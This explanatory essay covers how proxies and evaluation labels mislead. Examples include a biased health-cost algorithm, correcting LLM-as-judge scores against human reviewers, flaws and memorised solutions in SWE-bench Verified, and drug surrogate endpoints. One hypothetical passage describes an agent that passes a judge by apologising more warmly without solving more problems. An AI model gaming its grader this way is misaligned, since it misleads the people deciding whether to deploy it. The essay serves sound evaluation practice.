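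The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and linked them to health records and insurance claims. The algorithm looked fair when they checked its scores against cost, but not when they checked them against health. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year, compared with $4,995 for White patients. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

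The two checks disagreed because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to the way doctors and the health system treat Black patients. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and predicting cost more accurately wouldn't have helped, since the gap was in the costs themselves.

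To test whether the choice of proxy was responsible, the researchers trained new algorithms in the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Yet the two algorithms were fairly similar by ordinary measures of performance. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the first and 12.1% under the second, so someone looking only at accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of proxy.

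Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, but they didn't correct much of the error either. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, close to the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

The number of chronic illnesses is also a proxy for need, because it depends on what doctors have diagnosed and recorded. The researchers therefore also looked at blood pressure and at laboratory results such as blood sugar, which again showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The abstract reports that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% needs its own label because it is a simulated value. The researchers calculated it by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. They marked it "simulated" in their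 chart, but a reader who sees the number elsewhere may not know that.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a mix of health and cost instead, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. The fault lay in what the developers chose to predict, and developers of a newer model could make the same choice, even though these scores are more than ten years old and came from a much simpler kind of system than today's chatbots.

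### When experts supply the ground truth

Using experts' answers as ground truth can fail, even though it seems safer than using a convenient number such as cost. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how managers at a major US hospital evaluated five AI tools. Each tool had high reported accuracy, measured against answers from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them out in practice. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, adds that the study lasted 11 months and that several tools did extremely poorly in their pilots.

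Looking for an explanation, the managers began to question the experts' answers. The experts had to mark each case "yes" or "no", even when they were in doubt. In daily work, they handle doubt with practical know-how, but the tools had learned only from the recorded answers, which don't include it. The reviewers in the support example also have to tick a box when a transcript leaves them unsure.

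This was an observational study of one hospital and an earlier generation of AI tools. The tools may also have disappointed for other reasons, such as differences between the hospital's patients and those in the developers' data. So the study is better evidence that expert answers can hide a great deal of doubt than that this doubt caused all five tools to disappoint.

### Five ways a recorded outcome can miss its target

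Health costs and experts' answers went wrong in different ways. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, offer a way to sort such failures. They use "label" to mean the recorded value that a model learns to predict, and they examine how it can differ from the target, the quantity that people care about. Their table of techniques includes five published methods for combining human and machine decisions that assume the label equals the target.

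They first distinguish decisions that can change the outcome from those that can't. Counting the calories in a meal doesn't change the meal, so the only problem is *measurement error*, a systematic difference between the recorded value and the target. Giving a patient extra care changes the patient's health, so four more problems can arise. The right-hand column applies all five problems to the support company.

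| Problem | What goes wrong | How it could arise in customer support |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The recorded value differs systematically from the target | The database is correct but the customer's problem remains |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Staff stepped in to help, so the agent gets credit for their work |
| Selective labels | Outcomes exist only for people who got a particular decision | The log shows how the agent did only with customers sent to it |
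| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some groups | Staff sent the agent mostly easy complaints |
| Confounding | Something unrecorded affected both decision and outcome | Staff kept angry callers for themselves, and nobody logged anger |

Using health cost as a proxy introduces measurement error, and intervention effects can make that error worse. Guerdan and colleagues point out that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise the patient's costs while improving their health, so the proxy and the target move in opposite directions. Confounding is especially hard to correct because the analyst can't adjust for something that nobody recorded.

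The framework covers models that predict an outcome or a human rating, and explicitly excludes systems that generate text. Applying it to a support agent is therefore an analogy, but the five problems concern how people collected the data and could affect a chatbot's logs as easily as a hospital's. Guerdan and colleagues treat human ratings as proxies, which is stricter than classifying the 71% as directly measured. Either classification works if the entry records what the reviewers could and couldn't see.

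They also describe a quick way to catch a misfiled proxy, the "Oracle Test", which Chouldechova and colleagues proposed. People imagine a model that predicts the recorded value perfectly, then name the worries that would remain. The support team can adapt the test by imagining that the rule check gave 100%. Every record would be correct, but some customers might still be waiting for a refund, so the 91% belongs under "proxy", however reliably the script compares the records.

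## Checking how far a proxy is from the target

A director who reads "judged by a model" beside the 80% knows what kind of error to look for, but not how big it is. She can ignore the difference if the judge model's score is usually within a point of the reviewers' score, but if it is ten points higher, the agent misses the launch threshold. To measure the difference, the team needs a *validation sample*, a set of cases for which it has both the proxy and the reference measurement.

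The support team already has one, because its reviewers read 200 of the 5,000 pilot conversations that the judge model graded. These are the counts, invented like the rest of the example:

| | Reviewers passed | Reviewers failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model passed | 140 | 22 | 162 |
| Judge model failed | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

On the same conversations, the judge's pass rate was 81% and the reviewers' was 71%.

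### Drawing the sample

The team picked the 200 conversations at random, and the calculations below depend on that. If the reviewers had saved time by checking only the conversations that the judge failed, they would have agreed with it on 36 out of 38, estimated its accuracy at 95%, and missed the 22 conversations it wrongly passed.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) says that such a sample must be selected at random and that nobody may use it to improve the judge. If an engineer looks through the 22 wrong passes and rewords the judge's instructions to prevent them, the judge will do better on these 200 conversations than on the other 4,800, and the team will underestimate the judge's error. Arawjo counts even informal tweaks of this kind as cheating. The engineer needs a separate batch of labelled conversations for revising the instructions.

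A team comparing two agents needs human labels for both. If both agents answered the same enquiries, the reviewers should read both answers to each enquiry they select. It also makes sense to hide the judge's verdicts from the reviewers until they have given their own.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system, and his software does not calculate results from fewer than 15. These minimums are meant to keep the statistics reliable, and a launch decision may need many more labels. With 30 labels, the corrected result calculated below would have a margin of about 12 points on either side, too wide to tell whether the agent meets the 80% threshold. Even perfect agreement on 30 conversations would prove little, since a judge with a 10% error rate has about a 4% chance of getting all 30 right.

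### What a high agreement rate can hide

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 176 of the 200 conversations, or 88%. Of the other 24, the judge passed 22 that the reviewers failed and failed 2 that they passed, so its pass rate was 10 points higher than theirs. A judge that disagreed with the reviewers 12 times in each direction would also have an 88% agreement rate, but its pass rate would match the reviewers' 71%. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a judge's errors cancel out.

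Correlation can be even more misleading because it shows only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If reviewers score conversations from 1 to 4 and a judge always gives one point more, the correlation is perfect, but every one of the judge's scores is wrong.

Many researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. The support team's kappa is 0.68, which counts as "substantial" by a common benchmark. Arawjo ran simulations to test how safe it is to rely on such figures. He used judges with various biases to compare groups with no real difference between them, and counted how often a standard test reported a difference anyway. These false alarms should occur 5% of the time. For most agreement measures on rating scales, they were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which counts as "almost perfect" by the same benchmark.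 For pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa did mean fewer false alarms, but the rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

The false alarm rate stayed at 5% for simulated judges without a bias, so the extra false alarms came from the bias and not from disagreement itself. Arawjo deliberately included severe biases, so the 37% isn't a forecast for any particular judge. But it does show that a good agreement rate doesn't justify skipping the correction.

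### Correcting the judge's 80%

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published one correction in 1978, for tests that screen people for disease. It uses two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of good cases that the judge passes, here 140 of 142, or 98.6%. *Specificity* is the share of bad cases that it fails, here 36 of 58, or 62.1%. This judge recognises almost all solved problems, but it also passes 22 of the 58 unsolved ones.

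The judge's pass rate is made up of the good conversations it rightly passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes:

judge's pass rate = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true share = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the team's figures, that is (0.80 + 0.621 − 1) ÷ (0.986 + 0.621 − 1) = 0.421 ÷ 0.607, or about 69%.

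*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to judge models and shows that the error of an uncorrected score depends on how good the evaluated system is. The support judge would give a score of about 68% to an agent that solves 50% of problems and about 93% to one that solves 90%. It would overrate every agent with a true rate below about 96% and understate the gap between poor and good agents.

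The other correction, *prediction-powered inference*, is simpler to calculate and doesn't need the error rates. On the validation sample, the judge's pass rate was 10 points too high, so the team subtracts 10 points from the 80% and gets 70%.

The two answers differ because the judge passed 81% of the sample but 80% of the whole pilot. Prediction-powered inference subtracts that one-point drop from the reviewers' 71%, giving 70%. In the Rogan–Gladen formula, each one-point change in the judge's pass rate changes the estimated true share by about 1.6 points, because the judge passes so many bad conversations.

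Each estimate also needs a standard error, which measures how far chance in the sampling typically moves it from the true value. For prediction-powered inference, the team scores each of the 200 conversations +1 if only the judge passed it (22 conversations), −1 if only the reviewers passed it (2 conversations) and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.10 and the variance is 24/200 − 0.10², or 0.11. Dividing the variance by 200 gives 0.00055. Sampling error in the judge's pass rate on 5,000 conversations adds 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 5,000, or 0.00003. The standard error is the square root of the total, which is 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

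The human labels alone give a standard error of 3.2 points (the square root of 0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 200). The corrected figure is more precise because the gap between the judge's verdicts and the reviewers' varies less across conversations than the reviewers' verdicts do.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model, uncorrected | 80% | 0.6 points | 79% to 81% |
| Reviewers' 200 labels alone | 71% | 3.2 points | 65% to 77% |
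| Rogan–Gladen | 69% | 3.5 points | 62% to 76% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | 2.4 points | 65% to 75% |

The uncorrected score has by far the narrowest range, but that range is in the wrong place. Every method that uses the human labels puts the agent below 80%, so the team could have reached its decision without the judge. The judge makes the estimate more precise. With a refined version of prediction-powered inference, the 200 labels are as informative as about 380, according to Arawjo's formula. The gain depends on the squared correlation between judge and humans, which is 0.49 here. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2.

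The Rogan–Gladen estimate is slightly less precise than the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction with real judge models, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. The correction brought the scores of all six chatbots they studied closer to the human result, but none of the seven judge models made it more precise than the same number of human votes alone. On an easier test, one judge did well enough to be worth using.

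Judging which chatbot answer people prefer seems much harder than the invented support task. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in only 68.34% of comparisons between answers.

### When the corrections fail

Both methods need a validation sample that represents the cases under study. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work applying prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. A team that sends reviewers more of the kinds of cases that looked bad last week breaks this assumption and needs one of the newer versions designed for adaptive sampling. Neither correction accounts for a change in customers. The 70% applies to the pilot, and the people who write in after the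 launch may have harder problems.

If the team reuses an old validation sample, prediction-powered inference requires the judge's average error to stay the same, while Rogan–Gladen requires its sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. Suppose the engineers improve the agent until it solves 85% of problems, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change. The judge will report about 89.5%. Rogan–Gladen correctly turns this into 85%, but prediction-powered inference subtracts the old error of 10 points and gives 79.5%, so the company rejects an agent that is good enough.

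For this reason Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen. However, it overestimates the new agent's success rate if that agent's failures are harder to spot. Suppose the agent still solves 71% of problems but apologises more warmly, so the judge passes 34 of its 58 failures instead of 22. The judge's pass rate rises to 87%. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates then gives 81%, so the agent would pass the threshold although its customers are no better off.

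Something similar happened with real models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a public test with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% range of 19 to 49 points. The uncorrected scores also put Qwen ahead, but by less than 13 points, so the correction increased the error.

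This happened because Mistral Large was much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, which gives 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. The support judge scores 0.61. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. This score is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so when it is close to zero, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result.

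Refined prediction-powered inference, with fresh labels for each model, correctly identified the better model. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its range of 5.9 to 23.7 just missed the true value. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing whichever method gives the most appealing answer. Checking the judge's quality on both models first is sensible, but the comparison can still be wrong. On maths questions, the check looked fairly good and the two models were almost level, yet Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates still reported a clear lead for one of them.

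Replacing the judge takes less work than replacing the agent, because the reviewers' verdicts on the 200 conversations remain valid. The team can run the new judge on the same conversations and recalculate the correction. It has to do this even for a new version of the same judge model, because the old error rates were measured on the old version.

Rogan–Gladen can also produce impossible values. If the support judge passed fewer than 38% of conversations, the formula would give a negative success rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that sorted 65,704 pairs as similar or not, and says that it sets any negative result to zero. It also publishes the counts behind the error rates (61 of 70 and 91 of 94) and states its assumption that these rates are constant across all the pairs.

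Arawjo and Fiedler both provide checklists for publishing results from judge models, and the two overlap a good deal. Besides the judge's version and instructions, which belong on the label anyway, the support team would record how it chose the 200 conversations, which correction it used and the range around the result. It would also record the sensitivity and specificity, and whether the human labels came from the current agent or an earlier one. The table of four counts takes up little space and lets a reader redo the whole calculation.

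### Code that passes its tests

Corrections like these are possible only when somebody measures the target, or something near it. For well-known AI benchmarks, that often happens years later or not at all. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source programming projects, is an exception. An AI system writes a change to the code, called a patch, and an automatic grader runs tests on it. People can easily take a score of 60% to mean that the system can fix 60% of such problems in practice.

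Contributors to a real project propose a patch in a pull request (PR), and the maintainers, who look after the code, decide whether to merge (accept) it. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by five AI models. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the grader's pass rate.

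The reviewers also rejected many human-written patches. METR gave them 47 that the projects had accepted years before, without telling them this, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate was 24.2 points, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would still not have gone into the project. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

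The gap was larger when METR used the scores to estimate the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the grader's scores and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these estimates are less stable than those in the 2025 paper that introduced the method, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrower range of lengths.

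The study measured only how far one score was from one more realistic standard, for models released up to late 2025. More recent models might do better. The models tested had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise a patch after comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks.

The grader can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, although three experts had approved each one before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that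 the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that its model found hard, and faulty problems are hard for everyone. Picking problems this way helps find faults but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty.

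METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that the grader rejected. It checked this on patches for 27 problems and found one exception, but it hadn't chosen them at random either. OpenAI's audit suggests that exceptions are more common among the hardest problems. If so, the gap METR measured is somewhat too large, though METR found similar results when it corrected for the exceptions it knew about.

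OpenAI found another fault that comparing the tests' verdicts with the maintainers' would not reveal. Every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts from memory, so it must have been trained on them. A patch recalled from memory may be correct and pass both the tests and the maintainers' review, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new problem. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score, and the research institute Epoch AI now marks the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit found problems with that benchmark too. Tests written for a pull request check one specific change, and can be too strict for judging other ways of solving the same problem.

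### Benchmark scores and laboratory work

The SWE-bench grader and the maintainers judged the same patches, but in biology the proxy and the target can involve different activities. Language models have outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous work. However, these tests measure a model's answers rather than what a person can do with its help.

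Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured something much closer to the second in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without language models. The researchers had chosen the models for their results on relevant biology benchmarks.

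Four people in the language model group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five in the internet group (6.6%). A reader of the benchmark scores might have expected the language model group to do much better. But so few people completed the tasks that the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. The 95% range for the language model group's completion rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

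Other results suggested a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the group with language models also got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

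The trial is therefore evidence against reading benchmark scores as a direct measure of help in the laboratory, and weak evidence about whether the models helped. It tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones might give different results. The formulas above cannot use the trial to correct a benchmark score, because they need a proxy and a reference measurement for each case, and the benchmark's questions and people's work at the bench share no cases. The support team's 84% has the same problem, because a simulated customer has no real counterpart whose verdict the team could look up.

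### Human labels are noisy too

Reviewers also make mistakes, so before using their 71% to correct the judge's 80%, the team can calculate how often they would have to be wrong to explain the difference. If they wrongly fail 5% of good conversations and wrongly pass 5% of bad ones, a result of 71% means that the true share of good conversations is about 73%. For the true share to be 80%, they would have to be wrong about 15% of the good conversations and 15% of the bad ones. A second reviewer, reading some of the same conversations without seeing the first one's verdicts, would show whether an error rate that high is plausible.

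METR's maintainers were noisier than that, rejecting 32% of patches that their own projects had accepted. Most of these were near misses, since the maintainers judged the average human patch to be 90% of the way to acceptable. METR's adjustment assumes that they were equally harsh on AI patches, which nobody has verified. The 68% acceptance rate for human patches also comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of about 13 points, which METR's published ranges don't include. If we work back from METR's averages, a rate anywhere between 55% and 81% would leave a gap of roughly 16 to 30 points, so the noise makes the size of the gap uncertain but doesn't account for all of it.

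Human labels do more harm when their errors follow a pattern. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, studied ratings of classroom teaching, a task on which even experts were very inconsistent. One family of models appeared to outperform humans on the standard measures, but methods that accounted for the unreliable labels showed that both models and people had racial biases, and that some models relied on misleading patterns in the data. Hardy also estimated that adding a GPT model's ratings to human ones would make the ratings worse, while the other models could cut human costs by 80% and reduce bias for some tasks. A model that closely matches unreliable expert labels may have the same faults, so the experts' unreliability isn't a reason to trust the model instead.

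Comparing the judge with the reviewers can't reveal errors that both make. If both pass a conversation in which the promised refund never arrives, that conversation is among the 140 on which they agree, and both corrections count it as a success. To find such errors, the team would have to ask a random sample of customers whether their problem was solved.

If a senior reviewer rechecks only the 24 disagreements, every verdict she changes will move the human labels towards the judge's. For example, if she passes 10 of the 22 conversations that only the judge passed, the reviewers' pass rate rises from 71% to 76%, while any mistakes in the 176 conversations on which the judge and the reviewers agreed go uncorrected. She should also reread a random selection of those 176, without being told which conversations were disagreements.

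## Wording the label and placing it where people read the number

The support team now knows that its judge model's 80% is about 10 points too high, and that nobody has compared the simulated users' 84% with real customers. It still has to explain this to a director who may look at the results for less than a minute. The checking will have been wasted if the label is vague or placed where she won't see it.

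Medicine has dealt with this problem the longest, because doctors and regulators have relied on surrogate endpoints for decades. Researchers have also run experiments on how to tell people about these endpoints.

### How a surrogate misled doctors

After a heart attack, some people have frequent early extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test this.

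*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial of 1,498 people who had had a heart attack in the previous two years and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and the other 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial after following people for an average of ten months, because those on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from a disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, were 3.6 times as likely.

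*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs suppressed the extra beats. Researchers then tested a third drug in a follow-up trial, which they ended in 1992 because more people died on the drug than on the placebo.

The heartbeat counts were accurate, but people wrongly assumed that fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths. A patient could have read an accurate label such as "reduces extra heartbeats" as "helps me live longer", a dangerous mistake. To prevent that, the label also needed to say that nobody had yet tested the drugs' effect on survival.

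CAST's own result then needed a label, because doctors applied it too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended it to several other heart conditions, although the trial had enrolled only high-risk patients who had had heart attacks. A doctor who reads only "flecainide raises deaths" can't tell which patients the trial covered. The extra caution may still be sensible, since a lack of evidence about other patients doesn't show that the drug is safe for them.

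### Telling people that the evidence is indirect

In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors who study how people understand medical evidence, published a randomised trial of such labels. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) reports that 2,944 US adults took part. The researchers asked them to choose between two cholesterol drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved one drug based only on a surrogate endpoint, while the other had evidence about patients' health.

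A copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah lists the three versions people could see. One group got no statement about the open question of whether the first drug would help patients. The second got a non-directive statement, which raised the question and left the choice to the reader. The third got a directive statement, which also steered the reader towards a choice.

Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports the researchers' conclusion that brief explanations improved people's choices and that the non-directive version worked as well as the directive one. A label may therefore not need to tell readers what to do, as long as it states what is still unknown.

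Henry (2011), in *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*, reports that 39% of participants initially believed, wrongly, that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. Directors may similarly assume that a results table includes only good numbers.

Schwartz and Woloshin acknowledged that the choices in the trial were hypothetical. Participants also read an explanation, which the researchers considered short enough for a television advertisement, rather than a one-word label such as "surrogate". The trial therefore supports adding a sentence of explanation to a number in a table of results, but it is much weaker evidence for adding a one-word label.

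The FDA has since run its own experiments on *accelerated approval*, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. RAPS, an association of medical regulation professionals, quotes the agency as saying that advertisements for such a drug should disclose that the approval rested on a surrogate, that the link between the surrogate and the expected benefit is uncertain, and that further trials have to confirm it.

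In an FDA-cited analysis of drug companies' websites, 84% of disclosures gave the basis of the approval, 68% mentioned the unknown outcomes and 47% mentioned the confirmatory trials. So companies usually gave the basis but less often explained why it mattered. An evaluation team could easily make the same omission by writing only "judged by a model".

In its first experiment, the FDA showed each person a website for a fictitious drug with either no disclosure, a disclosure in the technical language that doctors get, or one in simpler language. OMB.report's *Accelerated Approval Disclosures on Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Websites* describes a plan to also vary the disclosure's size, colour and location, with 633 people in the main study. The agency expected people to notice prominent disclosures more often.

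AgencyIQ's *FDA’s Plan to Study Accelerated Approval* describes a further pair of studies, which use a website for an invented cancer drug. One compares five versions of the site. Four combine the two kinds of language with high or low prominence, and the fifth has no disclosure. The other study keeps the simple language and varies the content:

1. the basis of the approval
2. the basis and the unknown outcomes
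3. the basis and the confirmatory trials
4. all three

This design separates three decisions that teams usually make by taste: what to disclose, how to word it, and how prominently to show it. The support team could copy the design in an afternoon. It would show a different version of the results slide to each of three groups of colleagues who don't know the project, then ask each person, "Who decided that 84% of the problems were solved?" If many people answer "customers", the label has failed, even if it is accurate.

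*Communicating uncertainties associated with the benefits and risks of new cancer drugs* (2025) describes the protocol for a newer trial, which looks at what happens when there are several things to disclose. Everyone reads about a new drug's benefits and harms, and four of the five groups also read brief statements about sources of uncertainty. The researchers measure people's decisions before and after. The support team also has several things to disclose about its 84%, because language models both played the customers and marked the results.

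Professionals may need as much explanation as other readers. FDA's *Completed Research Projects* summarises a literature review suggesting that healthcare providers may misread complex charts of trial results. An engineer who knows what a judge model is can also misread a crowded table.

CONSORT is a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials. In 2024, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* extended it to trials whose primary outcome is a surrogate, changing nine of the original items and adding two. The extension treats a surrogate as a substitute for a named *target outcome* that matters directly to patients, such as death from any cause. It calls for fuller reporting because a surrogate makes the effect of the treatment more uncertain and because the trial may not provide enough information about harms.

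Harms are easy to overlook when language models play the users. A simulated customer can report that a problem wasn't solved, but it doesn't lose money when the agent sends a refund to the wrong account. If the label covers only the success rate, readers won't learn from it that the test could not have detected such losses.

### Naming the method or giving a warning

A label can name the method ("judged by a model") or warn the reader ("unverified"). The warning is easier to understand for people who know nothing about the method. A director who has never heard of judge models learns little from "judged by a model", but she understands that she shouldn't rely on a result marked "unverified".

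From this warning, she still can't tell what might be wrong. "Unverified" would be true of the 84%, the 91% and the made-up 4.5, but they need different treatment. The team would need to compare the 84% with results from real customers, check whether the correct records behind the 91% mean solved problems, and delete the 4.5. The word would also be false for the judge model's 80%, because the team has checked that figure and found it too high.

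The most useful wording names the method, then gives either the result of the check or what has not been checked. This resembles the non-directive statement in Schwartz and Woloshin's trial. Any result should be a number, because Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest that readers give too little weight to words beside a number.

| Vague label | Why it fails | Clearer label |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Readers can't tell what is missing | Nobody has compared the simulated users with real customers |
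| AI-assisted evaluation | People may have made the final judgement, or not | A language model graded all 5,000 conversations |
| Validated | The check may have been poor | On the same 200 conversations, the judge model's pass rate was 81% and the reviewers' was 71% |
| Synthetic users | Some readers will take this to mean paid testers | Language models played the customers |
| Preliminary | Readers will expect the final figure to be similar | A programmer typed in this score to test the page |

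The clearer labels are longer, so a team with room for only a few words should keep the ones that rule out the worst misreading. For the 84% figure, the worst misreading is that customers took part, so "no real customers" is a better short label than "LLM-based simulation", even though the second is more precise.

### Labelling some numbers and not others

If the team labels only the 84% as "simulated" because it worries most about that figure, a director may conclude that the team checked the other three numbers and found nothing wrong.

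Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found this pattern with news headlines. In two online experiments, a total of 6,739 US residents saw true and false headlines in the style of Facebook posts. When the researchers put warnings on some of the false headlines, people judged the headlines without warnings to be more accurate. This mistake is reasonable because a missing warning can mean either that someone checked the story and found it true or that nobody has checked it, and the reader can't tell which.

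MIT News reports that the problem disappeared when the researchers also put "Verified" tags on the true headlines. A headline with no tag was then one that nobody had checked.

Judging a headline differs from reading a results table, so the size of the effect may not carry over. A reader can often guess from a headline's content that it is false, but can't tell from "71%" how the team got it. That could make people rely more on labels, and on their absence, though nobody in these experiments judged test results. The support team can also label all four of its figures, which a social network can't do for all its stories. Pennycook and colleagues point out that misinformation is far easier to produce than to debunk, so fact-checkers will never get to every story.

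The label on the reviewers' 71% should be "Human reviewers read 200 conversations" rather than "Verified", because reviewers make mistakes too. The longer label gives readers a reason to trust the number and shows them its limits.

If every result is labelled, readers might stop noticing the labels, as they may with cookie notices. Short online experiments can't settle whether this happens. The FDA planned for its website study to take people no more than 20 minutes, which is very different from seeing the same words on a slide every Monday for a year.

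The wording of a label may affect whether people read it. If every cell in a table reads "AI-generated, may contain errors", readers soon learn that the label doesn't help them tell one number from another, so they have good reason to skip it. Labels that name the method differ from row to row, so they remain worth reading. For the same reason, the team should save its strongest warnings for the few cases, like the 4.5, where the number shouldn't be used for any decision.

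### A correct label at the bottom of a slide

In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation hit the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth about two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts. While it was still in orbit, Boeing engineers used a program called Crater to predict how badly the foam might have damaged the heat-resistant tiles, and presented the results on slides.

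The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) reprinted one of these slides with an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager in a hurry would conclude from this that the predictions erred on the safe side, so the real damage was probably smaller than predicted. Tufte points out that the title referred to the choice of test models, not to the predicted damage.

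Eleven short sentences followed the title, at six levels of indentation. The last one gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The foam was therefore 640 times larger than anything the engineers had used to calibrate the program. Later analysis reduced the ratio to 400.

The label on the slide contained the right numbers, but the engineers put it at the very bottom, under a title that implied the opposite. Tufte suggested a different title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

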